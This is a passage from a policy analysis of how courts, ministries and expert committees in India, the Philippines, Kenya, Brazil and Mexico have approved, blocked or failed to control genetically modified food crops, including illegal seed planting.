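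The most authoritative objection came from India's six main academies of science, engineering, medicine and agriculture, in a report Ramesh had requested. They concluded that the evidence showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that Bt brinjal was safe to eat and that its environmental effects were negligible. They advised releasing it to selected farmers in selected states, with a monitoring committee that excluded the suppliers. The report drew on a meeting of about forty scientists. A few dissented, arguing among other things that Bt proteins harm organisms other than the target insects and that pests would soon become resistant to them.

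The academies damaged their own case in September 2010, when the first version of their report reproduced passages from an article by P. Ananda Kumar, who had served on the second brinjal review. They had to rewrite the section on brinjal. Ramesh did not change his mind, and the moratorium stayed in place.

### The Supreme Court's own experts

The dispute over GM crops also reached the courts. In 2004 the group Gene Campaign petitioned the Supreme Court to suspend GM approvals until India had a better regulatory system, and Aruna Rodrigues and others filed a second petition in 2005. In September 2006 the Court told the GEAC to stop granting approvals. Eight months later it let the committee resume approving Bt cotton, so the judges too gave cotton an easier path than food crops.

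In May 2012 the Court appointed a Technical Expert Committee to advise it on field trials. The committee submitted an interim report that October, which the government summarised for parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Ban on Trials of GM Crops* (2012). The committee recommended a ten-year moratorium on trials of Bt food crops, no trials of any GM crop in places where that crop had originated or was most diverse, and no trials of herbicide-tolerant crops until independent experts had examined their effects, including those on livelihoods. The government called the report scientifically flawed and said the committee had exceeded its brief.

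The agriculture ministry also complained that it had no representative on the committee. One of the original members had not served, and the Court gave his place to R. S. Paroda, a former head of the state agricultural research council. The other members largely kept their position. The Supreme Court of India's *Final report of the Technical Expert Committee (TEC)* (2013) advised against more trials until the regulatory gaps were closed. According to Down To Earth's *Indefinite ban on GM field trials recommended*, Paroda did not attend the last meeting or endorse the report. He later submitted his own report.

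The government described both positions in the Lok Sabha's *Committee on GM Crops* (2014). Five members wanted trials on hold until the government had carried out all their recommendations, while Paroda considered the GEAC's existing safety rules for trials adequate. The majority's report and Paroda's both proposed improvements to regulation. The government sided with Paroda on trials and told parliament that neither it nor the Court had banned them. The majority's advice therefore did not directly stop any trials, but campaigners could now cite the advice of a court-appointed committee against the GEAC.

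### GM mustard and the split verdict

The next GM food crop India considered was Dhara Mustard Hybrid-11 (DMH-11), which a public centre at Delhi University developed without a foreign company. Pental, who had chaired the first brinjal review, led the work. Mustard flowers mostly pollinate themselves, which makes hybrid seed hard to produce, so the scientists used one bacterial gene to make the female parent's pollen sterile and another to restore fertility in the hybrid. A third gene, which helps breeders pick out the right plants, also makes the crop tolerate the weedkiller glufosinate. Higher yields of this oilseed would matter to India because it imports about 65 percent of its edible oil.

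The GEAC recommended the mustard for release in May 2017. In March 2018 it reconsidered and asked for field studies, including on honeybees, and that September it approved plans for bee studies at two sites. In August 2022 it appointed experts to judge whether those studies were still necessary. On 18 October it accepted their report and recommended release, and the ministry agreed a week later. Farmers could grow the mustard but not spray it with any herbicide.

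Petitioners challenged the approval, and on 23 July 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed on almost every point about the GEAC's evidence.

| Point in dispute | Justice B. V. Nagarathna | Justice Sanjay Karol |
|---|---|---|
| The expert report of 2022 | The GEAC simply accepted it and ignored its own earlier caution | The experts had a limited task, and the GEAC made the decision itself |
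| Did the GEAC consider the case properly? | No. It changed its position without giving reasons | Yes. The approval was independent and reasoned |
| The Technical Expert Committee | The GEAC wrongly ignored its recommendations | Its criticisms do not make the approval unlawful |
| Herbicide tolerance | The GEAC never determined whether the mustard counts as herbicide-tolerant, and nobody could enforce the ban on spraying | Whether to ban such crops is a question of policy, not for a court |
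| The precautionary principle | Requires long-term health and environmental studies before release | Allows field testing under safeguards, which produces the missing evidence |

Much of the disagreement came from how the judges understood the approval. Karol treated it as permission for further field testing, and on that view it makes little sense to demand all the evidence beforehand. Nagarathna treated it as a release into the environment that nobody could fully reverse, in a country where mustard has great native diversity. The permit's wording supports her, since it authorised "environmental release", allowed commercial use under the seed law and required labels on seed packets.

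Nagarathna also found that no representative of the medical research council had attended the decisive meeting and that the experts had relied entirely on foreign studies. She held that safety findings from abroad could not simply be applied to India. In October 2022, the month India approved DMH-11, Australia's gene technology regulator licensed a GM Indian mustard from the German company BASF and judged its risks negligible.

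Karol argued that judges are poorly equipped to weigh scientific evidence, so a court should ask whether officials followed a lawful process and leave the merits to them. However, Nagarathna's strongest findings also concerned process, because a committee that asks for a study and then drops the request should be able to explain why.

Both judges asked the Chief Justice to appoint a new bench to reconsider the approval. They directed the environment ministry to consult the states, farmers and scientists on a national policy for GM crops. They also required the government to check the credentials of every expert who takes part in decisions, and to make sure they declare conflicts of interest. The judges suggested putting these requirements into binding rules.

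### Where things stand

*India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* reports that in December 2025 the US agriculture department still described India as undecided, with Bt cotton the only GM crop approved for planting. In February 2026 a panel of ministers began to review the future of GM food crops, particularly trials of GM mustard. The research agency BMI links the government's interest to the rising cost of poultry feed. IANS's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption of GM, GE* (2026) reports that in July the state research council, the seed industry's federation and a trust that Paroda chairs held a meeting that called for approvals with deadlines.

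The government has sounded firmer on imports. The trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said on 3 November that India had never allowed in any GM product and never would, according to Business Standard's *India will never allow imports of genetically modified products* (2026). But India allows imports of oil from GM soybeans and canola, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told the government to apply its labelling law to GM edible oil. Goyal may not count refined oil, which contains almost no DNA or protein. His position would still allow India to approve its own GM mustard, just as China favoured domestic GM seed while keeping foreign firms out. Some farmers already plant herbicide-tolerant cotton illegally, without waiting for a decision.

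### What went wrong

The evidence for Bt brinjal was strongest on food safety. Two GEAC reviews and the academies found no sign of harm, and critics mostly objected that the studies were too short or were done by people they didn't trust. The evidence was weaker on how the crop would affect wild relatives and whether the borer would become resistant. Independent laboratories could have studied both questions while a few farmers grew the crop under supervision, as the academies proposed.

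The GEAC's lack of independence did more damage. Its co-chairman led the review of its own application, and members had institutional interests in the result. Ramesh therefore had reason to distrust advice that may well have been right. But more independence alone would not have settled the matter. Ramesh did not follow the advice of the academies, which had no role in approving the crop, and the government rejected the advice of the court's experts, who were independent of the GEAC.

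The biggest failure in the brinjal case was that India had no rule for what a minister must do after disagreeing with the committee. When Argentina's officials had doubts about HB4 wheat, they set a condition that Brazil could meet, and the wait ended after 19 months. Nobody could tell when Ramesh's condition had been met, because he did not define it and no agency had a duty to produce the evidence. A rule could have required him to name the missing studies, find funding for them and decide again by a fixed date. He might still have refused, because the states were so strongly opposed, but he would have had to defend the refusal against new results.

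That explanation does not fit the mustard, because the ministry accepted the GEAC's advice within a week. The fault lay with the committee, which had asked for bee studies in 2018, approved the crop without them in 2022 and, in Nagarathna's view, gave no adequate reason. She also held that the 1989 rules on granting approvals give the ministry no part in the decision. On that reading, Ramesh had no power under those rules to block the brinjal either, although the parent Act lets the central government issue binding directions. The policy the two judges ordered is meant to deal with consultation and conflicts of interest, but their directions do not settle who decides when a minister and the GEAC disagree.

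## How did campaigners and courts stop GM crops in Kenya and the Philippines?

In India, a minister held back a GM food crop that the expert committee had cleared. The Philippine government wanted its GM food crops, but campaigners sued and judges stopped the crops. In Kenya, the Cabinet banned GM food in 2012 and a later Cabinet lifted the ban. Judges still kept the crops out for long periods while lawsuits went on.

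### The eggplant trials

The University of the Philippines Los Baños, a state university, developed a Bt eggplant with the same inserted gene as the brinjal that India shelved and Bangladesh released. The agriculture department's Bureau of Plant Industry let the university run field trials at seven sites. Opponents attacked the plots first. Davao's city government had the plants there pulled up in December 2010, and two months later Greenpeace activists uprooted others in Laguna, south of Manila. The bureau certified trials as completed at only four sites, but those trials gave the university the data it needed for later applications.

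In April 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, challenged the trials in the Supreme Court. They asked for a writ of kalikasan ("nature" in Filipino), a remedy the Court had created in 2010 to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A petitioner must show that an unlawful act or omission threatens this right, and that the damage could harm people in at least two cities or provinces. This is hard to prove, but the Court's rules of evidence make it easier. When scientists cannot be fully certain whether an activity harms the environment, judges must apply the precautionary principle and give the right "the benefit of the doubt".

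In the first case, the Philippine Court of Appeals ordered the university to stop its GM eggplant trials in May 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 8 December 2015 (Philippine Court of Appeals, 2024). The justices reasoned that poor smallholders grow most of the country's eggplants, and that nobody could undo contamination in a country with so many native species. They also struck down the 2002 rules under which the government had approved Bt maize, and froze all GM applications until the government wrote new rules.

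Five Philippine government departments issued new rules in 2016. The rules brought the health and environment departments into every decision and barred scientists from reviewing their employers' pending applications. They also required an elected local official to sit on the biosafety committee that each developer sets up for its field trials.

Torres and Domingo (2016), in *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*, reported that the Supreme Court reversed its ruling that July, granting nine motions from the crop's supporters. The trials had ended and the permits had expired, so the justices found nothing left to stop. They called any future threat "more imagined than real" and said they should never have ruled on the merits. The stricter rules that the earlier judgment had prompted stayed in force.

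### Golden Rice gains a permit and loses it

The state-run Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) was developing Golden Rice with the Philippines-based International Rice Research Institute. In August 2013 about 400 protesters broke into a field trial in Camarines Sur province and destroyed the plants. The developers later dropped that version of the rice because it yielded too little, so the attack set the project back less than it might have. In 2017 PhilRice applied to test a different version under the new rules.

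The bureau approved a field trial of Golden Rice in May 2019, its use as food that December and commercial planting in July 2021. No other country had approved it for commercial planting. MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others had protested throughout and asked for a formal hearing. In 2021 they appealed to the agriculture secretary, who rejected the appeal in June 2022. On 17 October 2022 they asked the Supreme Court for the writ again. The next day the bureau approved Bt eggplant for commercial planting.

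The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. In December three judges questioned both sides' experts together. On 17 April 2024 they revoked the Golden Rice permit and told PhilRice and the university to stop commercial planting and related work on both crops.

### What the judges relied on

The judges began with the disagreement among the experts. A community doctor testified that skin complaints had risen in villages near Bt maize fields, but had not been able to do a full study. Other witnesses for the petitioners said that wind carries rice pollen 110 metres and that bees carry eggplant pollen for kilometres. The government's experts replied that both crops mostly fertilise themselves, and they cited a 2016 review in which the US National Academy of Sciences found no harm to human health. Without deciding who was right,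 the judges held that "the overall safety guarantee thereof is still unknown" and that the precautionary principle therefore applied. By that reasoning, opponents could block almost any new crop by finding a few scientists who dissent.

The judges' criticism of monitoring was better supported. The 2016 rules told the bureau and other agencies to monitor GM crops after release. Geronima Eusebio, who ran the bureau's biotechnology office, testified that her staff visited Bt fields 45 and 75 days into each season, mainly to check for resistant insects. Nobody tracked consumers' health, because the assessors had found the GM crops substantially equivalent to ordinary ones. The court concluded that regulators conducted "no genuine, exhaustive, independent, and active monitoring" and just waited for a developer or consumer to report a problem.

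The judges also criticised the government's 2021 rules, which did not explain how agencies should monitor crops, did not require labels and let commercial permits run without an expiry date. The rules took their deadlines from a law meant to speed up business permits. Eusebio said that assessments took six or seven months in practice, because the deadline was suspended whenever assessors asked for more data.

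The missing local official was a much smaller fault, but it was enough on its own to invalidate Golden Rice's permit. PhilRice's biosafety committee in Isabela province had no member listed as an elected official when it endorsed the trial in 2017. PhilRice added one in July 2019, two months after the bureau had issued the trial permit and around the time the trial began. One of the original members was an elected village councillor, but the application listed her as president of a rural women's federation. The judges refused to count her and wrote that "mere substantial compliance" was not enough. They held that the trial permit was invalid, and that the commercial permit was also invalid because it depended on a valid trial.

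The two crops could return once the agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The agencies can meet the legal requirements by drawing up a monitoring plan. But no scientist can prove that any food is safe, and that condition is as vague as the one Ramesh set for Bt brinjal.

### The campaigners' case and the scientists' reply

The campaigners' strongest argument was about who made the decisions. PhilRice answers to the agriculture department, whose bureau issued PhilRice's permit and whose secretary rejected the appeal. The chair of the Isabela committee that endorsed the risk assessment worked for PhilRice. In 2017 the government's own anti-poverty commission passed on civil society groups' complaints that nobody had consulted the public properly or assessed the risks independently.

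The government replied that the health and environment departments had made their own assessments, and that a panel of scientists from outside the agriculture department had reviewed the application. The local councils of Muñoz and San Mateo, where PhilRice grew the trials, had held public hearings and supported the trials. The hearings and the councils' support are better evidence of local consent than one councillor's signature on a form, but they are weak evidence of consent from people elsewhere who would live with the crop.

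The campaigners also wanted studies of what had already happened with GM crops in the Philippines. One campaigner described "sige-sige" maize, which farmers in Mindanao had bred by crossing GM maize with a traditional white maize that people eat. It spread without a permit, and she testified that the regional agriculture office did nothing when her side reported it. Scientists on the government's side argued that, because regulators have limited money, monitoring makes sense only where an assessment has found a possible risk. That is a sound rule for setting priorities, but Filipinos had been growing Bt maize for twenty years, and even a modest health survey in the maize provinces could have tested the doctor's claim.

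Mael Jethel Kapunan, an organic rice farmer who stood to lose his organic certificate if GM seed got into his crop, told the judges that he would oppose Golden Rice even with monitoring, insurance and a complaints procedure. Danilo Marzan, an eggplant farmer on the other side, said the fruit and shoot borer had destroyed 80 percent of his crop and that insecticide was expensive and killed useful insects. The judges recorded what he said, but they applied a precautionary rule that protects people from environmental harm and does not give similar weight to the harm of going without a crop.

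### A different GM rice goes through

The April ruling had also frozen every GM application in the country until the agencies reported on monitoring. The freeze would have bound developers who had taken no part in the case. On 15 August 2024 the judges lifted it, according to the Inquirer, "lest we be accused of violating a fundamental right (to due process)". The ban on Golden Rice and Bt eggplant remained.

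This change probably allowed the government to approve another GM rice in April 2026. PhilRice developed the rice, HIZ039, which contains more iron and zinc, to reduce anaemia and stunting in children. ISAAA's approvals database entry, *HIZ039*, lists rice as the source of an added gene. PhilRice says the rice could supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that preschool children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. ISAAA says the next steps are to register varieties, deploy them in the field and evaluate their nutritional effect.

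MASIPAG demanded that the government suspend its approval of HIZ039, a rice enriched with iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports the group's complaint that officials had approved the rice despite the flaws that courts had found in the 2021 rules. MASIPAG's larger objection was that children lack iron because their parents are poor, so higher wages would help more than new rice. The Philippines now bars a rice with added beta carotene but allows one with added iron and zinc from the same institute. This is hard to defend as a judgment about risk, since no court has found that the first is more dangerous.

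PhilRice, which calls Golden Rice a "transformative technology" for poor communities, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. It also wanted an immediate order lifting the ban, according to *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (Arcalas, 2024). The Court was still reviewing the case on 1 December 2025, according to a US agriculture department paper cited by the Manila Bulletin (2025), and no ruling has been reported since.

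ISAAA, which was a party to the eggplant case in 2015–16, ran a workshop with Bayer for judges, academics and regulators in September 2025. A year later, with support from an industry association, it took members of the judiciary to a seed plant, including people from the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. Science seminars for judges are reasonable, but an independent academy would be a better host while the appeal is pending.

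### Zambia refuses food aid

African governments were refusing GM food well before the Kenyan lawsuits. In 2002 drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize that included GM grain. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison and turned it down. Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Malawi accepted GM maize if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even the milled grain, so it was worried about more than GM maize spreading its genes to local crops.

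Mwanawasa sent a team of Zambian scientists and economists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, which advised him to keep refusing the GM maize. They pointed out that Zambians eat maize at almost every meal, far more than the Americans who had been eating the GM grain without apparent harm. UN agencies, including the World Health Organization, had said the food was unlikely to be dangerous. The World Food Programme removed the maize and looked for other supplies, but hungry villagers broke into at least one store first. The mass starvation that some American officials had predicted did not happen, but people had to wait for replacement food when there was already maize in the country.

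### A rat study and a ban in Kenya

Kenya had a biosafety law from 2009 and a National Biosafety Authority to apply it. By 2012 the authority had written rules for laboratory work, release, trade and labelling. That September, Gilles-Éric Séralini, the French biologist who had opposed Bt brinjal, published a study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. His team had given 200 rats GM maize, the weedkiller Roundup or both for two years, and reported that these rats developed more tumours and died earlier than rats on ordinary food.

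The study could not support that conclusion. Each group had only ten rats, and the strain often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the findings that autumn. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, although its editor found no fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014. A later EU-funded study with larger groups found no harm from the same maize.

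Kenya's Cabinet acted without waiting for this debate, banning GM food imports and the open cultivation of GM crops on 8 November 2012, seven weeks after the rat study appeared. Beth Mugo, the public health minister, cited the study. Séralini had tested a herbicide-tolerant maize, but the ban also covered the insect-resistant maize that Kenyan scientists were working on.

According to the 2025 ruling in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (Kenya Law), the ban was to last until the government had reviewed the science. Mugo appointed a task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu, but the government never published its 2014 report. The Cabinet exempted Bt cotton in 2019 and kept the ban on food crops.

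### Was Europe behind it?

Paarlberg blames Europe for much of this caution, most fully in his book *Starved for Science* (2008). He argues that African governments feared losing European customers, European aid agencies helped to pay for strict biosafety systems, and European campaign groups supplied the arguments. There is good evidence for some of his argument. Zambian officials worried about exports such as baby corn, German aid supported the African Union's biosafety work, and a French study gave Kenya's Cabinet its reason for a ban.

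Trade with Europe is the weakest part of the explanation. Kenya sells Europe tea, flowers and vegetables, but hardly any maize. South Africa sells Europe far more farm produce than Zambia does, yet it approved GM maize in 1997. Kenya lifted its ban in 2022 even though European shoppers had not become more accepting of GM food.

African opponents also had their own reasons for objecting. In Zambia, a Jesuit research centre and an agricultural college outside Lusaka argued against GM maize, mainly because they feared that small farmers would come to depend on seed companies. The Kenyan plaintiffs included the Law Society, a peasants' league and residents of Kitale, in the country's main maize belt. A small farmers' forum had sued as early as 2015, while Kenya's ban was still in place, because it expected the government to lift it. Foreign money also supported the pro-GM side. American aid and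 the Gates Foundation paid for much of the work on Kenya's Bt maize, and Monsanto supplied the gene. Europe probably made caution easier and gave opponents terms in which to argue for it, but their distrust of seed companies and their own officials had local origins.

### The ban ends, and the courts bring it back

On 3 October 2022, during a severe drought and three weeks after President William Ruto took office, the Cabinet lifted the ban. It said it was following the recommendation of a task force on GM food, but Kenyans could not check this because the task force's report, the Thairu report, was still secret. Nine days later the biosafety authority approved the release of a Bt maize. The state agricultural research organisation, KALRO, had applied for the release in 2015.

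Within months, opponents had filed four petitions in different courts. In December 2022 the High Court suspended the Cabinet's decision because of "the global uncertainties surrounding GMOs". In June 2023 a judge declined to join the Law Society's case to the others. She held that the Environment and Land Court could rule only on the right to a clean environment, and that the other petitions raised wider rights issues that belonged in the High Court.

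The Environment and Land Court rejected the Law Society's main arguments on 12 October 2023. According to Kenya Law's *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023), Justice Oscar Angote found that the biosafety authority had advertised the application and held a public meeting in Nairobi. He held that the Cabinet had no duty to consult the public before deciding, and observed that it had not done so before the 2012 ban either. He rejected the Law Society's complaint about secrecy because it had never asked for the documents in writing. He also found that Kenya's laws could deal with the risks of Bt maize, but did not decide whether the maize was safe, because the petition had not asked him to. However, he held that KALRO needed an environmental licence as well as the biosafety authority's approval before it could release the maize.

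A year later, in November 2024, Justice Lawrence Mugambi struck out the remaining petitions on the ground that Angote had already decided the issue. The hold on the Cabinet's decision lapsed, and the Kenya Peasants League went to the Court of Appeal. It had a good argument, because in June 2023 another High Court judge had kept the cases separate on the ground that they were different.

On 7 March 2025, almost ten years after KALRO's application, three appeal judges barred the government from taking any further step to implement the Cabinet's decision until they had heard the appeal. They wrote that GM crops are "extremely difficult, if not impossible to reverse" once in the country, and noted that the government had not contested this. The government could have argued that maize does not survive long without farmers and that grain for milling need never be planted. The judges' worry is more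 convincing for seed, since many Kenyan smallholders save maize to replant and neighbouring fields cross-pollinate. The order covered both seed and grain. The judges put the appeal on a fast track and thought that "a couple of months of sedimentation" would be "well worth the wait".

### What persuaded the judges

| Ruling | What the court did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, May 2013 | Stopped Bt eggplant trials | Possible irreversible harm, weak rules |
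| Philippines, December 2015 | Upheld the ban and froze GM applications | Uncertain risk, weak rules |
| Philippines, July 2016 | Reversed the 2015 ruling | The trials were over |
| Kenya, December 2022 | Put the end of the ban on hold | Uncertainty |
| Kenya, October 2023 | Rejected the main challenge but required a licence | Adequate laws and consultation |
| Philippines, April 2024 | Stopped Golden Rice and Bt eggplant | Uncertainty, no monitoring, faulty committee |
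| Kenya, November 2024 | Struck out the other petitions | Another court had decided the issue |
| Kenya, March 2025 | Put the end of the ban on hold again | Hard to reverse, arguable appeal |

None of these courts found that a GM crop had harmed anyone. The campaigners won because of scientific uncertainty and on procedural grounds. The courts took their evidence of actual harm, such as the doctor's account of skin complaints, only as a sign that experts disagreed.

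Angote and the Philippine judges both applied the precautionary principle, but Angote ruled mostly for the government, so the principle alone did not decide the outcome. He asked whether Kenya had adequate laws and institutions on paper, and Kenyan farmers were not yet growing a GM food crop that would test them. The Philippine judges could question the officials responsible for monitoring GM crops, and learned that little monitoring was taking place.

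In Kenya, temporary court orders mattered more than final judgments. The campaigners lost in 2023 and again in 2024, yet court orders kept the ban in place for most of the time from late 2022 onward. A judge deciding on a temporary order compares a short delay with a step that may be permanent, so delay usually seems safer. The judge does not have to consider how much delay earlier orders have already caused.

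## Did bans and moratoria keep GM crops out?

Courts in Kenya and the Philippines stopped ministries and public institutes, which generally obey court orders. Farmers are harder to stop if they can get the seed elsewhere. In Brazil, farmers planted GM soybeans for years in defiance of a court order, and the government eventually changed the law to allow the crop.

### Brazil's smuggled soybeans

Brazil set up its expert committee, the National Technical Commission on Biosafety (CTNBio), in the mid-1990s and let it overrule the health and environment ministries. On 29 September 1998 CTNBio approved Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean for five years. It considered the gene unlikely to spread to other plants, since soybeans mostly pollinate themselves and have no wild relatives in Brazil. It still required Monsanto to monitor weeds, insects and soil microbes and report every year.

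The consumer group IDEC, supported by Greenpeace, sued over Brazil's approval of GM soy because nobody had done a formal environmental impact study. The country's 1995 biosafety law required one, according to Franke, Greco and colleagues (2009), in *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil*. The federal environment agency joined the suit against the government but later withdrew. In December 1998 a court suspended the approval. Pedroso and Colli (2019), in *Breve história da Lei de Biossegurança do Brasil*, quote the judge's warning that genetic engineering might breed a civilisation of "alien hosts". Colli is a former president of CTNBio, the national biosafety commission, and the article openly favours the commission. The missing study was a better reason for the suspension than the judge's warning, but the suspension also halted the only plan for monitoring the crop.

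GM soybeans were already growing in Brazil by then. Farmers in the southernmost state, Rio Grande do Sul, had been planting seed from Argentina since at least 1997, and called it "Maradona soy" after the Argentine footballer. Pedroso and Colli describe one farmer who had heard the seeds were sterile. He planted some in his backyard, sprayed the plants with glyphosate, harvested the beans and sowed them, and the second crop grew too.

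Smuggled soybeans spread quickly because farmers could replant what they harvested. A hectare yielded about 2.8 tonnes and needed less than 100 kilograms of seed, so a farmer who saved the whole harvest from one hectare could sow at least 28 hectares the next season and more than 20,000 after three seasons. Farmers had good reason to plant them, because one herbicide replaced a mixture of several. *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, a US agriculture department paper (Silva 2005), cites a Brazilian estimate that GM soybeans cost 20 percent less to grow.

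Nobody knows how much illegal GM soy Brazil grew. Franke and colleagues cite a US Department of Agriculture estimate that 30 percent of the country's soybean area was GM by 2001, while Silva, writing for the same department, put the share at 15 to 20 percent in 2004/05, which is still millions of hectares.

The ban restricted scientists much more than farmers. Researchers needed a full impact study for a trial plot of 40 square metres, the same kind of study that Brazil required for a hydroelectric dam. Pedroso and Colli say that the ruling paralysed Brazilian biotechnology research for five years. That may be an exaggeration, but a public institute, unlike farmers, could hardly get around the ban with seed smuggled from Argentina.

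### Legal after the harvest

When President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2003, an illegal GM crop was about to be harvested. Some campaign groups wanted the government to burn it. Burning it would have destroyed the income of thousands of farmers, including some whom the state had settled on redistributed land, and the government would probably have faced claims for compensation. The government instead issued temporary measures that let farmers sell the 2002/03 and 2003/04 harvests, and a law in January 2005 did the same for the next one.

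The decree covering the second of these harvests allowed only farmers who already had GM soybeans to plant them, according to Just Food's *Brazil's GM soybean ruling comes under fire*. Farmers who had obeyed the court therefore had to keep growing the more expensive crop. The attorney general asked the Supreme Court to strike down the decree because there was still no environmental study. *State of exception in the regulation of genetically modified organisms in Brazil* (Pelaez, 2009) describes how two successive governments used improvised legal measures like this one to get around the precautionary rules.

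Brazil's Biosafety Law of March 2005 replaced these improvised measures with a permanent system. It enlarged CTNBio from 18 to 27 members, with seats for nine ministries and for specialists in fields such as consumer protection and family farming. CTNBio now decides whether a crop needs an environmental impact study, and once it has found a crop safe, no other body can block the release on safety grounds. A council of ministers can still refuse a crop for social or economic reasons, including the risk of losing an export market. India has never separated the scientific decision from the political one in this way.

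IDEC thought the law gave CTNBio too much power, and in June 2005 the federal prosecutor challenged the law in the Supreme Court at the group's request. The government continued to strengthen the committee. From 2007 CTNBio could approve a crop by a simple majority instead of two thirds, and in 2008 the ministers decided to stop reviewing its technical decisions.

Legal status gave the authorities some control over where GM crops grew. CTNBio approved Bt cotton in March 2005 but kept it out of regions with wild or traditional cotton, such as the Amazon and the Pantanal wetlands. Smugglers would not have respected those boundaries. Monsanto also began collecting its fee at the mill. Farmers who declared their GM soybeans paid 1 percent of the crop's value in the first season, and those caught not declaring them paid 3 percent.

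GM varieties covered about two thirds of Brazil's soybean area by 2007. The share is now close to 100 percent, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a pro-biotechnology site.

### How common was illegal planting?

The African Biosafety Network of Expertise's *Adoption Processes and Regulatory Challenges for Genetically Modified Crops in Developing Countries* (2013) looked at the 11 countries that grew more than a million hectares of GM crops in 2012. Farmers waited for approval and then planted approved seed in only five of them, and the other six were all developing countries.

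| Country and crop | Illegal planting | Legal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, soybean | From the late 1990s, with seed from Argentina | 2003, for one year at first |
| Paraguay, soybean | From 1997, about 80 percent of the crop by 2004 | 2004 |
| Bolivia, soybean | From the late 1990s, through family networks | 2005 |
| Pakistan, cotton | From 2002 | 2010 |
| India, cotton | From 2001, perhaps over half of Bt cotton in 2004 | 2002 |
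| China, cotton | After 1997, when illegal varieties at one point outnumbered legal ones | 1997 |

The network, an African Union body that helps governments build biosafety systems, concluded that slow and restrictive rules encourage the illegal planting they are meant to prevent. Brazil, Paraguay, Bolivia and Pakistan fit that argument well. China and India fit it less well, because most of their illegal seed reached the market after Bt cotton was approved. Farmers there could buy legal seed, but the approved varieties did not meet demand and unapproved seed was easy to find. Quicker approval would have helped, but the seed trade also needed policing.

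A bigger limitation is that the count excludes any country where a ban worked, because that country would not have grown a million hectares of GM crops. The six cases show that bans often fail when farmers badly want the crop, but not how often bans fail in general.

Uncontrolled planting also hurt some farmers who took part. The first illegal Bt cotton in Pakistan did badly because it was not suited to local conditions. In China, approved varieties gave higher yields with less pesticide than unapproved ones.

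### India's herbicide-tolerant cotton

India has approved no herbicide-tolerant GM cotton, but farmers widely plant illegal seed that combines Bt genes with tolerance to glyphosate. *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* cites estimates of 3.5 million illegal packets sold in 2017 and 7.5 million in 2020–21. Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026) gives the latest estimate as 12.5 million packets, compared with a total cotton seed market of 55 million. The illegal seed covered 2.6 to 2.9 million hectares in 2025–26, or 24 to 30 percent of India's cotton area.

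Two seed industry associations that want the government to approve the crop supported the study behind the latest figures. They are also losing business, since sales of the leading legal seed fell by 22 percent between 2022 and 2026. But independent evidence is consistent with the study. In May 2025, Ambika Subash, a doctoral student in economics, surveyed more than 80 farming households in Dhar district, Madhya Pradesh, for Down To Earth's *Silent spread*. Nearly half had bought the seed at least once in the past five years, and all of them knew it was probably illegal.

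Most buyers of illegal seed want to save on weeding. Weeding by hand costs 12,000 to 15,000 rupees an acre, according to the industry study, while glyphosate costs 750 to 850. Farmers in Dhar paid 1,500 to 2,100 rupees for a packet of illegal seed, against 900 to 1,000 for legal seed. At roughly two packets an acre, the illegal seed costs at most 2,400 rupees more and can save over 11,000 on weeding. Families who weed their own fields save less cash, but many farmers in Dhar cannot find labourers because the workers have left for seasonal jobs in Gujarat. About 90 percent of those surveyed also said that pests kept attacking their legal Bt cotton.

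Farmers who buy illegal cotton seed in India take on all the risk, because the trade falls outside the country's seed laws and they have no quality guarantee or legal recourse if the crop fails (Jha 2026, *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*). The seed arrives by bus or mail order without a receipt, and one buyer suspected that the company named on his packet did not exist. Some farmers in Dhar found that one popular brand, "Killer", yielded less by weight, and went back to legal seed.

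Their neighbours have no such choice. Pollen can carry the genes into ordinary cotton, and Indian farms are too small to keep the two apart, according to the cotton scientist Keshav Kranthi in *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton*. About 42 percent of the samples in the industry study carried four inserted genes, including Vip3A, an insect-resistance gene that India has never approved. Nobody makes sellers of illegal seed supply ordinary cotton for a refuge, the strip that keeps some susceptible insects alive. India's refuge rules worked badly even with legal seed, but regulators can at least tighten the rules for legal sellers.

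The seed associations blame the regulator for all this. But Monsanto's Indian joint venture withdrew its application for a herbicide-tolerant cotton in 2016, in a dispute over government policy on sharing technology. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, applied again in 2021. In 2018 the government appointed a committee to investigate the illegal crop, but it never published the committee's report.

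### Mexico and Peru

Mexico has kept GM maize out of commercial fields since the 1990s. Maize was first domesticated there, and many farmers still sow native varieties from saved seed. The government stopped allowing trials in 1998 but let some resume in the north from 2009. In September 2013 a judge suspended all further permits after farmers' groups, scientists and campaigners brought a class action.

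President Andrés Manuel López Obrador then tried to remove GM maize from food as well. His 2020 decree set a 2024 deadline, and a second decree in 2023 narrowed the ban to maize for tortillas and dough. The United States challenged the restrictions under the North American trade agreement, and in December 2024 a dispute panel ruled that Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Mexico dropped them, and in March 2025 it amended its constitution to prohibit planting GM maize, which the dispute had not covered.

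In October 2026 Mexico's Supreme Court agreed to take over a case about GM maize from an appeal court, according to SinEmbargo's *SCJN atrae juicio sobre maíz transgénico y semillas nativas* (2026). El Imparcial's *La Suprema Corte falló a favor del maíz mexicano* (2026) reported that the Court had ruled in favour of protecting native maize until the case is decided.

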